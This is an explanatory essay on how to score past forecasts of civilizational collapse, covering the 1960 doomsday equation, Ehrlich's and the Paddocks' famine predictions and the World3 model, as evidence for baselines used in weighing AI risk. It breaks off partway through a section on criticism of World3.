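# Forecasts of civilizational collapse: their track record, and the baseline they justify for weighing AI risk

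## What a collapse forecast claims and how it can be scored

A forecast of civilizational collapse is a prediction that industrial society will suffer a rapid, lasting and large loss of population, output or social complexity. Scientists have made such forecasts since the 1960s, citing population growth, food shortages, pollution, or the depletion of oil and metals as the cause, and many gave a date. Enough of those dates have passed for the forecasts to have a track record.

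The track record of collapse forecasts matters to the argument over advanced AI because both sides rely on a baseline, meaning how they expect the world to go if nobody builds advanced AI, or if it arrives later. Someone who thinks civilization is heading for ruin anyway has reason to accept more risk from AI than someone who expects another century of rising incomes. People often leave this baseline unstated. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) states its baseline explicitly, and includes in it a level of existential risk that looks set to rise even without AI. Past forecasts of collapse are some of the best evidence on how well anyone can judge such a baseline, but scoring them requires first establishing what the forecasters claimed.

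### What counts as collapse

Much of the literature starts from the archaeologist Tainter's definition in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He considers a society to have collapsed when it displays "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical ...". "Established" means the society had held that level, or had been building toward it, for more than one or two generations. Tainter therefore treats the end of the Carolingian Empire as a failed attempt at empire-building, not a collapse. "Rapid" means no more than a few decades, and he classes slower or milder losses as weakness and decline. The signs he looks for include weaker central control, less specialization of work, less trade, less monumental building and a smaller territory under one government.

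Critics have disputed both the speed and the complexity criteria in this definition. Many of Tainter's examples took centuries, according to *How Civilizations Fall*, which offers a rival theory of slow, stepwise disintegration. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, point out that if collapse only meant lost hierarchy, it would include the break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century, which most people celebrate. They propose instead that a society collapses when it loses the collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people, at a minimum water, food and security. Their test case is the end of the classic Maya period, between 900 and 1000 CE. Scholars agree that the divine kings largely disappeared, but disagree about whether Maya society collapsed with them. Under their definition, the answer depends on whether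 the missing people starved or moved away.

Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on the definition of collapse. Suppose an analyst had predicted in 1980 that the Soviet Union would collapse within fifteen years. The analyst would have a good case under Tainter's definition, since the central state disappeared and its territory split into fifteen countries. The case is much weaker under the welfare definition because, although death rates rose, most people still had food, water and some kind of police.

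The scale of a collapse matters as much as its definition. In *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022) distinguish local collapse, for which they cite Syria as a suggested example; a "broken world", in which collapses are widespread but some governments and large cities survive; and global collapse, in which no functioning nation states remain. People also use "collapse" loosely for outcomes that fit none of these.

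| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of a state | One society loses its government or its ability to provide for its people, while others carry on | The Western Roman Empire |
| Collapse of global civilization | States stop functioning everywhere, large cities empty and world population falls | No past case; a chain of climate-driven state failures is one imagined route |
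| Global catastrophe | More than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years | A pandemic or nuclear war that killed over 800 million people today |
| Extinction | No humans survive | An asteroid strike too severe for any group to outlast |
| Stagnation | Output or living standards stop growing, without a large loss | Flat incomes for a century, with institutions intact |

The 10 percent threshold is a convention. Forecasting tournaments, such as the one Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, need a fixed threshold so that every participant answers the same question. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) use 10 percent for global decimation and 25 percent for global catastrophe, and concede that both numbers are partly arbitrary. An event can also satisfy one row of the table without satisfying another.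 A pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity without bringing down any government. A global collapse of the kind Steel and colleagues describe might take a century or more, which is too slow for either the five-year test or Tainter's limit of a few decades.

All the historical collapses were local. *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, a 2024 comment, argues that Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá, often cited as fallen civilizations, collapsed locally and then reorganized, with successor societies taking over much of what was left. Tainter thought that this pattern had ended. He argued that in a world full of complex states, a failing country would be absorbed by a neighbour or propped up from outside, so the next collapse would have to be global. His forecast has done badly for single states, since Somalia's central government fell in 1991 and no other state absorbed the country.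 He gave no date for a global collapse, so nobody can score that part of the forecast.

### Forecast, projection, scenario

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, with a date or a probability. A projection describes what would happen if certain assumptions held. Climate scientists, for example, assume a path for future emissions and use a climate model to calculate the resulting warming. The assumed path is a scenario. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, defines a scenario as a plausible description of the future based on a consistent set of assumptions, and adds that scenarios "are neither predictions nor forecasts". Writers on collapse often use "scenario" to mean the whole model run, including both the assumptions and the results.

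This matters because people often defend a failed collapse forecast by saying "it was only a scenario", and sometimes that defence is fair. Suppose a modeller shows industrial output falling after 2020 if resource use keeps growing at 4 percent a year. Resource use then slows, and output keeps rising. The modeller has made no false statement, so a critic cannot count the missing collapse as a failed prediction. The critic can still check whether the assumption was reasonable when the modeller chose it, and can rerun the model with the true figures for resource use to see whether it reproduces actual output. If resource use had grown at 4 percent and output had risen anyway, the model would have been wrong. World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, should be scored in the same way.

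But an author who uses this defence cannot claim a success when the world happens to resemble a run they gave no probability. If a dozen runs range from collapse to stability, one will probably end up close to the data.

Some authors also make forecasts while denying that they are predicting anything. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrote in their 1967 book *The Year 2000* that they were not trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, but they then listed one hundred technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reads the list as a set of forecasts. That seems right, because "very likely" plus a deadline is a forecast even if the writer disclaims prediction. Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo are more consistent. They say that their three collapse scenarios "are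 not predictions", and they give no dates or probabilities, so there is nothing to score.

### Hazard rates

For an event that could come in any year, a single date is a poor way to express a forecast. A hazard rate fits better. It is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is h, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through t years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself t times. For small h this is very nearly

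S = exp(−ht)

where S is the chance that the event has still not happened after t years. At 0.1 percent a year, ht over a century is 0.1, and S is about 90 percent. At 1 percent a year, ht is 1, and S is about 37 percent. Both rates sound small, but one makes catastrophe this century unlikely and the other makes it more likely than not.

Solving the formula for the hazard gives h = −ln(S)/t, which allows forecasts over different periods to be compared. For example, a forecast made in 2026 of a 10 percent chance of global catastrophe by 2100 implies an average hazard of about 0.14 percent a year.

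All this assumes that h is constant, which is a strong assumption when people keep inventing new weapons and medicines. If h changes, the sum of the yearly rates replaces ht. For example, if the hazard rose steadily from 0.1 to 1 percent a year over a century, the chance of avoiding collapse throughout that century would be about 58 percent.

Hazard rates also show how much evidence a period without collapse provides. Fifty years without a collapse would have a probability of about 95 percent if the hazard were 0.1 percent a year, 61 percent if it were 1 percent, and less than 1 percent if it were 10 percent. Half a century of survival is therefore strong evidence against forecasts of imminent collapse, but it does little to distinguish between the two lower rates.

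### Calibration and the null model

A single probability forecast can rarely be judged right or wrong. If a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance of famine and the famine comes, the forecaster may have judged badly or been unlucky. A calibration test therefore uses many forecasts, checking whether the events a forecaster gave a 20 percent chance happened about 20 percent of the time.

Kahn and Wiener's list shows how such a test works and how much it depends on interpretation. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each of the hundred innovations "a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. Richard Albright later had eight experts rate the results on a five-point scale, and they judged about 45 percent of the forecasts accurate. If Kahn and Wiener expected nine in ten to come true, they were far too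 confident. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, on which "great likelihood" meant something like 65 to 90 percent, but the book's next list counts against it. Kahn and Wiener presented the 25 "less likely" possibilities on that list as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which allows probabilities up to 83 percent, so they must have considered the first hundred more likely than that. For comparison, when untrained people say they are 90 percent sure of an answer to a general knowledge question of medium or high difficulty, they tend to be right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

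The Brier score, a common measure for individual forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a collapse never came, a forecaster who gave it a 90 percent chance scores 0.81, one who gave it 10 percent scores 0.01, and one who gave it 1 percent scores 0.0001. These scores quickly identify forecasters who confidently predict collapses that do not happen, but they barely separate 10 percent from 1 percent, a difference that matters enormously for policy.

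A forecast can also score well because the question was easy. Anyone can correctly predict that world population will exceed five billion in ten years. To show skill, a forecast has to beat a null model, a simple rule that needs no insight, such as "the trend continues". A forecast from 1980 put world population at 6.35 billion in 2000, up from 4.1 billion in 1975. The true figure was a little over 6.1 billion, so the forecast was off by only 3 or 4 percent. But a straight line from 1975, at the early 1970s pace of about 75 million a year, gives just under 6 billion, which is about as close.

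The obvious null model for collapse is "no collapse this year". It has been right globally every year so far, and no forecaster who predicted a global collapse by a date now past has beaten it. But it would give no warning in the year a collapse happened, so its perfect record does not make it a safe guide.

### Why old forecasts resist scoring

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) examined how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He looked for systematic evaluations of past forecasts, collected examples of his own, and commissioned a new evaluation from researchers who had done one before. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much from any of this evidence.

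Vague wording was the first obstacle. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but nobody can say what accuracy would have fulfilled a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988. Forecasts of collapse are especially prone to vagueness. According to the article *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, the concept needs a variable that declines and a threshold that marks the loss of basic function. Scoring a forecast also requires an area and a deadline. "Industrial society cannot survive on its present course" specifies none of these. "World population will fall by a quarter between 2030 and 2050" specifies all four, though it still lacks a probability.

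Precise wording does not help if the data are missing. One forecast made in 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The evaluators found two sources, but neither had figures for 2000, and the answer also depended on what counts as a city.

Muehlhauser's next problem was that most forecasters either gave no degree of confidence or used words such as "possibly" and "likely", which readers interpret very differently. Without numerical probabilities, their calibration can't be tested. The older long-range exercises also rarely allowed comparison with a null model, such as random guessing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock could make that comparison in his studies of expert political judgement because he gave each question a fixed set of answers. If the question was whether a state's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, for example, a "dart-throwing chimp"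 would be right one time in three.

Muehlhauser also doubted that the forecasters had much reason to be accurate. A famous warning could bring its author readers and influence decades before anyone could score it. Even for the most prominent long-range studies, he found no sign that anyone connected with the original work had gone back to check the forecasts.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about things that seldom change, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, though not on every subject. So expertise can somewhat improve forecasts decades ahead, at least where the question is precise and there are past cases to learn from. There are no past cases of global collapse, so forecasters have to base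 its probability on a model, the fates of smaller societies, or their own judgement.

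## Forecasts of overpopulation and mass famine

Most forecasts of collapse through overpopulation descend from an argument that the English economist Thomas Malthus published in 1798. Malthus thought that an unchecked population would double every 25 years, as the population of the young United States was then doing. Farmers could grow more food by clearing more land and working it better, but he thought that at best they could add the same amount every 25 years. At these rates, a country that started with one unit of each would have 16 units of people and 5 of food after a century, and 256 units of people and 9 of food after two.

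No country could get that far. Famine and disease would raise the death rate, or late marriage would lower the birth rate, until the population matched the food supply. Malthus thought these checks operated all the time, and he gave no date for a catastrophe, so his argument can't be scored as a forecast. His two steps describe the centuries before 1800 fairly well, when harvests grew slowly and population growth tended to use up the gains. They fit the period since then badly, but they became popular again in the 1960s, when world population was growing faster than ever before. The forecasters of that period did give dates, and they predicted a loss of population, either worldwide or across the poor countries.

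### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, an article in the journal *Science*, kept Malthus's first step and threw out the second. The three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. In the usual model of an animal population, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, crowding lowers the growth rate and numbers level off. The authors supposed that humans were different because they can communicate and cooperate. More people would mean better technology and better protection from nature, so the growth rate would rise with the population. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and obtained

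N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year.

The exponent is close enough to 1 to ignore. Population is then a constant divided by the number of years left until late 2026, so it doubles each time the number of years left halves. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 34 years, the one after that 17, and the next about 8. Infinitely many such doublings fit into 67 years, so the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Exponential growth never does this, because each doubling takes as long as the last. If the growth rate is proportional to the population N, then dN/dt = cN², where c is a constant, and 1/N falls by c every year until it reaches zero, at which point N is infinite.

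Von Foerster and his co-authors were partly joking. The date in the title, Friday 13 November 2026, matches the fitted value of 2026.87, but the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Their subtitle also made the result conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years. But they wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and they used the result to argue for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold families to just above two children. They thought technology would keep up with the need for food, so their descendants would not starve but would "be squeezed to death". The paper is best read as a projection, with an absurd end point meant to show that the trend had to break. Their 1962 follow-up in *Science* was titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population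 Studies".

The equation did well for about thirty years, as the table shows. The table gives world population in billions and, for comparison, a null model in which population grows 20 percent a decade, roughly the rate in the 1950s.

| Year | Doomsday equation | Null model | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
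| 2020 | 26.6 | 9.0 | 7.8 |

Until the early 1990s the real population was slightly ahead of the equation. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the follow-ups to the original article, including Umpleby's 1987 contribution to *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But the null model did better in every year shown, so the equation never showed any forecasting skill. It gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026, while the actual figure in October was around 8.3 billion, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

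The equation failed because birth rates fell. It requires the growth rate to keep climbing, from 1.7 percent a year in 1968 to 2.7 percent in 1990 and 14 percent in 2020. The actual rate peaked at about 2.1 percent in the late 1960s and has since fallen to less than half of that. By the 1980s growth was clearly too slow for the equation, but the error did not appear in the population totals for several more years, because population had grown faster than the equation predicted in the previous decades.

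*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) refits the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. It plots 1/N, where N is the population, against time, so that hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line falling to zero. The data follow such a line only from about 1700 to 2000, so von Foerster and colleagues were wrong to think that the pattern had held for two millennia. The line does reach zero in 2030, close to the date they gave. Yakovenko attributes the faster growth after 1700 to fossil fuels.

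After 2000 the data bend away from the line, and Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The fall is hard to believe, because the formula makes it a mirror image of the rise and doesn't account for births or deaths. The population would have to shrink by an average of 75 million people a year. Only about 60 million a year now die, so births would have to almost stop or deaths would have to rise sharply. The estimate of 8.3 billion that DeGeurin cites is already above the predicted peak, although Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower.

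### The famine forecasts

The best-known forecasters of the 1960s repeated both steps of Malthus's argument. William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. They argued that populations in poor countries were exploding while farm output there stood still. They predicted that a "Time of Famines" would be clearly evident by 1975 and that the affected countries would be unable to pay for the food they needed. According to *Book Review*, a hostile socialist review from 1968, they also claimed that from 1975 the United States would be unable to feed the hungry nations in addition to meeting its domestic and commercial demand.

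The Paddocks therefore proposed allocating American food by triage, the method army doctors use to decide whom to treat. They listed India, Egypt and Haiti among the countries that "can't be saved" and should get no food, and Pakistan and Tunisia among those that should get it. According to The PorPor Books Blog, they knew about the high-yield wheat that the plant breeder Norman Borlaug was developing but judged that it would not be enough to save countries like India.

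The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich reached far more readers with *The Population Bomb* (1968), which he wrote with his wife Anne. It begins "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." It then predicts that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" whatever anyone does, and that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". Later editions extended the period to include the 1980s. Ehrlich went further in 1970, predicting that "at least 100-200 million people per year will be starving to death" over the next ten years, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t*.

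About 50 million people a year were dying of all causes at the time, so Ehrlich was predicting that starvation alone would kill two to four times as many. Starvation at that rate would have killed 14 to 27 percent of humanity in five years, which meets the tournament's definition of a global catastrophe. These forecasts are specific enough to score, unlike many forecasts of collapse.

Famines did occur in the 1970s. In Ethiopia, drought and then floods ruined crops in Wallo province. *Time* put the deaths at about 100,000 but warned that nobody knew the true number because there were no reliable population records. Bangladesh had a famine in 1974, and Cambodia had one later in the decade. Estimates of famine deaths vary widely, but the worldwide total for the decade was probably a few million, around a hundredth of what *The Population Bomb* predicted.

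The encyclopedia article *The Population Bomb* says that the world death rate fell from 13 per 1,000 people a year in 1965–74 to 10 per 1,000 in 1985–90, and that calories per person rose by 24 percent while the population more than doubled. Figures from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization show a similar rise in food supply, from about 2,360 calories per person per day in the mid-1960s to about 2,800 in the late 1990s. In sub-Saharan Africa, however, food supply per person rose by only about 7 percent over the same period.

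The Paddocks deserve slightly more credit than Ehrlich. They expected food crises in several poor countries by 1975, and Ethiopia, Bangladesh and the countries of the Sahel all had one. But the crises were temporary, and the Paddocks were wrong about which countries were beyond help. India and Egypt have both grown to well over twice their 1967 populations without a famine near the scale they forecast. American grain exports, which the Paddocks expected to run short, more than doubled during the 1970s.

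They also misjudged how famines happen. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, when it suffered a famine, than in the years on either side. Floods had put farm labourers out of work just as rice prices rose sharply, so people starved because they could not afford the food available. Comparing total food with total population, as Malthus, Ehrlich and the Paddocks did, is therefore a poor way to predict famine.

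### What the harvests and the birth rates each contributed

The Green Revolution was the spread of new wheat and rice varieties through Asia and Latin America from the 1960s, along with the fertilizer and irrigation they needed. Older varieties grew tall and fell over when farmers fertilized them heavily. Borlaug's wheat had short, stiff stems that could hold up a much heavier head of grain. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, so Malthus's second step already did not hold in India, which the Paddocks had judged beyond saving.

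World cereal yields rose from about 1.4 tonnes per hectare in 1961 to about 3.1 in 2000, on nearly the same area of land, while the population doubled. Had yields stayed at their 1961 level, the same land would have produced about half as much grain per person in 2000 as in 1961. This comparison overstates what the Green Revolution prevented, because farmers would have ploughed more land as prices rose, and because the world figures include gains by American and European farmers. In 2003 the economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin tried to allow for such responses to higher prices, and estimated that without the new varieties, people in developing countries would have eaten 13 to 14 percent fewer calories in 2000. That would have meant much more malnutrition, but it does not obviously support the popular claim, which Gizmodo repeats, that Borlaug saved a billion lives.

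Birth rates fell just as dramatically. Women had an average of about five children in the mid-1960s and now have between 2.2 and 2.3, close to the level at which a population stops growing in the long run. In 2008 The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reported that Ehrlich himself attributed the decline to education (especially of women), new jobs for women, easier access to contraception and the rising cost of a large family. Most demographers would give a similar list, perhaps adding that parents have fewer children when more children survive. Government pressure played a part in some countries, most of all in China, but it can't be the main cause everywhere. Brazil's fertility fell from about six children per woman to below two without any national programme to limit births.

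Larger harvests, with some help from food aid, prevented the famines forecast for the 1970s. Birth rates fell too late to explain it. If the world's population had kept growing at the peak rate of 2.1 percent a year after 1968, it would have reached about 4.6 billion in 1980 instead of 4.4 billion. Having 3 or 4 percent fewer people to feed could not have prevented hundreds of millions of deaths. The gap would have grown to about 12 percent by 2000. Today there would be nearly 12 billion people instead of 8.3 billion, and it would have been much harder to keep raising the amount of food per person.

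Ehrlich and the Paddocks could not easily have known how far birth rates would fall, but the Paddocks had considered the new wheat and dismissed it. They were wrong to be almost certain about something that depended on how quickly millions of farmers would adopt it.

### Ehrlich's defence

In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) maintained that the basic message of *The Population Bomb* was more important than it had been forty years earlier. They called the book "much too optimistic about the future" because it had said little about dangers such as climate change. As for the predicted famines that had not occurred, Paul Ehrlich suggested that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968.

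That figure does not show that the forecast was right. It covers about four decades, while the forecast covered one. It also includes deaths from diseases made worse by hunger, which were already common when the Ehrlichs wrote the book. They had predicted a large increase in the death rate, but it fell.

The Ehrlichs had a stronger defense of their scenarios. *The Population Bomb* contains several imagined futures, including one, partly reprinted by Gizmodo, in which the United States announces in 1974 that it will send no more food to India or Egypt. The Ehrlichs said that these were stories to help readers think about the future, and regretted using them because critics treated them as predictions. Critics still do this, as when the Washington Examiner says that Ehrlich "prophesied" lifeless oceans by 1979. That claim shouldn't count as a failed forecast, because it comes from a 1969 magazine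 piece that he wrote as an imaginary history of the coming decade. The opening lines of *The Population Bomb* should count as one, because they describe what will happen in the 1970s without any conditions.

Ehrlich also appealed to his scientific standing. "If I'm always wrong so is science, since my work is always peer-reviewed", he wrote after a television interview brought new criticism, according to the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich’s Population Bomb*. But reviewers in 1968 could judge only whether a manuscript's argument looked plausible at the time. Ehrlich said less in his own defense after he lost a bet on metal prices to the economist Julian Simon in 1990.

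### The dispute over the PNAS tribute

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, at 93. On 18 November, five days after the doomsday equation's date, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a tribute to him, and the old argument started again.

Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that the PNAS tribute to Ehrlich called him a "visionary", gave only one paragraph to his most influential book, and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. PNAS has published similar tributes to Stephen Hawking and Daniel Kahneman, and Demsas points out that other researchers have since largely confirmed some of their best-known work. On this view, an honest tribute to Ehrlich would have said how his predictions turned out. Bolt (2026), in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*, also attacked the tribute on the conservative site Townhall.

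Demsas also criticizes Ehrlich for the policies he supported. He wanted the United States to press India to sterilize men who already had several children, and to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilized more than 8 million people, in some cases making ration cards conditional on the operation. It is uncertain how much of this was due to Ehrlich. Dorling, in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, says that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. But the United States was pressing India on birth control before Ehrlich's book appeared. In 1966 President Johnson held back wheat shipments until India adopted a vigorous family planning programme.

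Even sympathetic accounts concede part of this. The campaign group Population Connection, which Ehrlich helped to found, leaves open whether he inspired the Indian programme, but says in *The response to Paul Ehrlich’s death* that the book's openness to coercion "certainly deserves criticism". One piece in *Tributes to Paul R. Ehrlich*, a collection from MAHB, another organization he co-founded, argues that he was right about "the things that matter", if not about every timeline, because a growing human economy strains a finite biosphere.

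Demsas's title goes too far, since Ehrlich's work on how butterflies and plants evolve together helped to found a field of biology. He was arguably also right about the damage people do to other species. But the central forecast of *The Population Bomb* was mass starvation, and it was wrong about the direction of change as well as the timing. Food per person was rising when he wrote the book and kept rising afterwards.

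## How the Limits to Growth model produces a collapse

Malthus, Ehrlich and the Paddocks compared food supply with population. The World3 model also includes industry, minerals and pollution, and calculates how each affects the others between 1900 and 2100. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by Dennis Meadows, developed it from an earlier model by the engineer Jay Forrester. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) is the team's account of its results, written for the Club of Rome, an association of about seventy scientists, industrialists and officials. A collapse in World3 is a large, lasting fall in world population and in industrial output per person.

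### Stocks, flows and delays

A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, such as the number of people or factories. A flow is the rate at which a stock changes, such as births per year. When a change in a stock affects its own flows, they form a feedback loop. More people have more babies, which adds more people, and this positive loop produces exponential growth. More people also means less food for each person, which raises the death rate, and this negative loop slows growth. Many of these effects take time. A baby cannot become a parent for about fifteen years, and a pollutant may take twenty years to cause cancer.

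*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues) lists five sectors in World3: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. In the population sector, deaths depend on food, health services and pollution, and births fall about a generation after industrial output per person rises. The capital sector's output goes to consumer goods, schools and hospitals, and tractors and fertilizer, and the rest goes to new factories. Food output depends on the area of farmland and how much machinery and fertilizer farmers use.

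The last two sectors are very simplified. World3 treats all non-renewable resources as a single stock, and each unit of industrial output uses some of it. Pollution is also a single stock. Industry and farming add to it, natural processes slowly remove it, and at high levels it shortens lives and reduces harvests.

Two positive feedback loops drive growth in the model. People produce more people, and factories produce more factories. Every limit acts by weakening one of these loops.

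### The standard run

The standard run assumes no great change in human values or in how the world economy works. It begins in 1900 and roughly follows history until 1970, when 95 percent of the original resources are left. At the 1970 rate of use they would last 250 years, but use grows with industry. If use grows at a rate r, a supply that would last S years at its initial rate of use will last ln(1 + rS)/r years. At 4 percent growth, a 250-year supply lasts about 60 years.

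In World3, industry gets into trouble well before resources run out, because miners exhaust the best ores first and then need more machinery for each tonne of metal. Obtaining resources takes 5 percent of industrial capital at first, 20 percent when 40 percent of the resources remain, and 50 percent when 30 percent remain.

Some round numbers, close to World3's own settings, illustrate how growth slows and then reverses as extraction takes up more capital. Suppose industrial capital is worth 100. The part not used for extraction produces a third of its value in goods each year, and industry reinvests a third of those goods. Capital lasts 14 years on average, so about 7.1 wears out each year. With 5 percent of capital in extraction, investment is 10.6 and capital grows by about 3.4 percent a year. With 20 percent in extraction, growth drops to about 1.7 percent. With 50 percent, investment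 is only 5.6, less than the amount wearing out, so capital shrinks. That leaves less output to invest the next year, and the same feedback loop that made industry grow makes it keep shrinking.

Farming declines along with industry because it has come to depend on factory-made fertilizer, pesticides and fuel. Hospitals also lose supplies. Population keeps rising for a while because the large generations already born are still having children. Then lack of food and medical care raises the death rate until the population falls.

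The 1972 graphs have no vertical scales and only a vague time axis, but *Lethal Model 2*, by the Yale economist Nordhaus (1992), gives figures for the version of the model that three of the original authors published twenty years later. In that version, the collapse is enormous but takes decades. Food per person peaks in 1994. Industrial output per person peaks around 2010 and falls to about 5 percent of its peak by 2100. Population peaks around 2035 and falls by more than half by 2100, an average decline of at least 1 percent a year.

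### Why delay turns a limit into overshoot

Growth can slow as it approaches a limit and then level off without a collapse. Whether it does depends on how quickly people respond, which a much smaller model can show.

A hypothetical farming district sits above an underground reservoir that holds 1,000 units of water. Rain adds 100 units a year, and any excess runs off. Each well pumps one unit a year, so the district can support 100 wells indefinitely. The farmers start with 50 wells and increase the number by 25 percent a year until they learn that the water level is falling. They then stop building, and a tenth of the wells wear out each year until the number is back to 100. The table compares farmers who learn of the fall at once with farmers who learn of it four years late.

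| Year | Wells, prompt news | Water left, prompt news | Wells, late news | Water pumped, late news | Water left, late news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 122 | 978 | 122 | 122 | 978 |
| 6 | 110 | 968 | 153 | 153 | 925 |
| 7 | 99 | 969 | 191 | 191 | 835 |
| 9 | 100 | 969 | 298 | 298 | 498 |
| 11 | 100 | 969 | 241 | 241 | 189 |
| 13 | 100 | 969 | 195 | 171 | 0 |
| 14 | 100 | 969 | 176 | 100 | 0 |

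If the news arrives promptly, the district overshoots slightly and settles at its limit. When the news is late, the district builds three times as many wells as the rain can supply, because the stored water makes up the difference. The existing wells keep emptying the reservoir for years after the farmers stop building. Pumping falls by two thirds between year 9 and year 14, leaving many of the wells useless. If salt had seeped into the empty reservoir and halved the usable supply, pumping would have dropped to 50, half of what the district could once have sustained. In World3, intensive farming does this kind of damage by eroding the land.

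Delay does much less harm when growth is slow. If the farmers had added only 5 percent more wells a year, with the same four-year delay, the number of wells would have peaked at 126 and the reservoir would never have fallen below 900 units. The Meadows team compared the world economy to a car, which a driver with slow reactions can still drive safely at low speed.

World3's farmland and pollution work much like the reservoir. Its non-renewable resources are different because nothing refills them, so an industry that kept using them at the same rate would fail even if it learned of the depletion promptly.

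### What happens when the limits move

The team then changed the assumptions to see whether the collapse would go away. The table gives five of the runs.

| Scenario | What changes | What ends growth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Nothing | The rising cost of resources |
| Doubled resources | Twice the resources in 1900 | Pollution, which cuts harvests and raises deaths |
| Recycling and pollution control | Doubled resources, with resource use and pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | A shortage of farmland |
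| Comprehensive technology | The same, plus doubled crop yields and fully effective birth control | Soil erosion, depletion and pollution together |
| Stabilized world | Technology, plus constant population and industrial capital | Deliberate policy, with no collapse by 2100 |

Doubling the resources delays depletion only slightly. By the formula above, a 500-year supply lasts 76 years at 4 percent growth, 16 years longer than a 250-year supply. Meanwhile, industry grows larger and pollutes more. In the comprehensive-technology run, population levels off for a time and average income nearly reaches the American level of 1970, but the decline still begins before 2100.

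To avoid collapse, the model needs limits on the growth of both population and industry. When the team held population constant from 1975 and changed nothing else, industry grew even faster, used up the resources and collapsed. In the successful run, births equal deaths from 1975, and from 1990 new investment only replaces worn-out capital. People also spend more of their income on services and less on manufactured goods. Average income settles at about half the American level of the time, three times the world average. In a less strict version, couples want two children, and the target for industrial output per person is close to its 1975 level. That run is also stable, but if the same policies start in 2000, food and resources run short before 2100.

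These runs understate what technology can do because each improvement happens only once, usually in 1975, while industry keeps growing every year. That growth eventually outweighs any single improvement. If resource use per unit of output instead fell by 4 percent every year while output grew by 4 percent, total use would stay about constant and the 250-year supply would last about 250 years. Nordhaus similarly argues that doubling a stock or a crop yield leaves the causes of decline in place, so the extra runs cannot show that collapse is hard to avoid.

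The team had a reason to doubt that such improvements could go on indefinitely. At one sugar-beet plant, removing the first 30 percent of the organic waste cost less than a dollar a pound, but once 95 percent had been removed, each further pound cost $60. Costs that rise like this make it hard to clean up as fast as industry grows. But these figures are for one method at one time, and a different process might produce less waste.

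### Data, prices and substitution

Nordhaus had first attacked this kind of modelling in 1973, in "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data". He complained that none of the relationships in Forrester's earlier model, World2, came "from actual data or empirical studies". Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018), a defence of the modellers by the chemist Ugo Bardi, recounts Forrester's reply. Forrester said Nordhaus had taken one equation, which linked birth rates to living standards with everything else held fixed, and compared it with national figures in which everything else varied. When Forrester ran the whole model, birth rates fell as incomes rose, as they had in reality.

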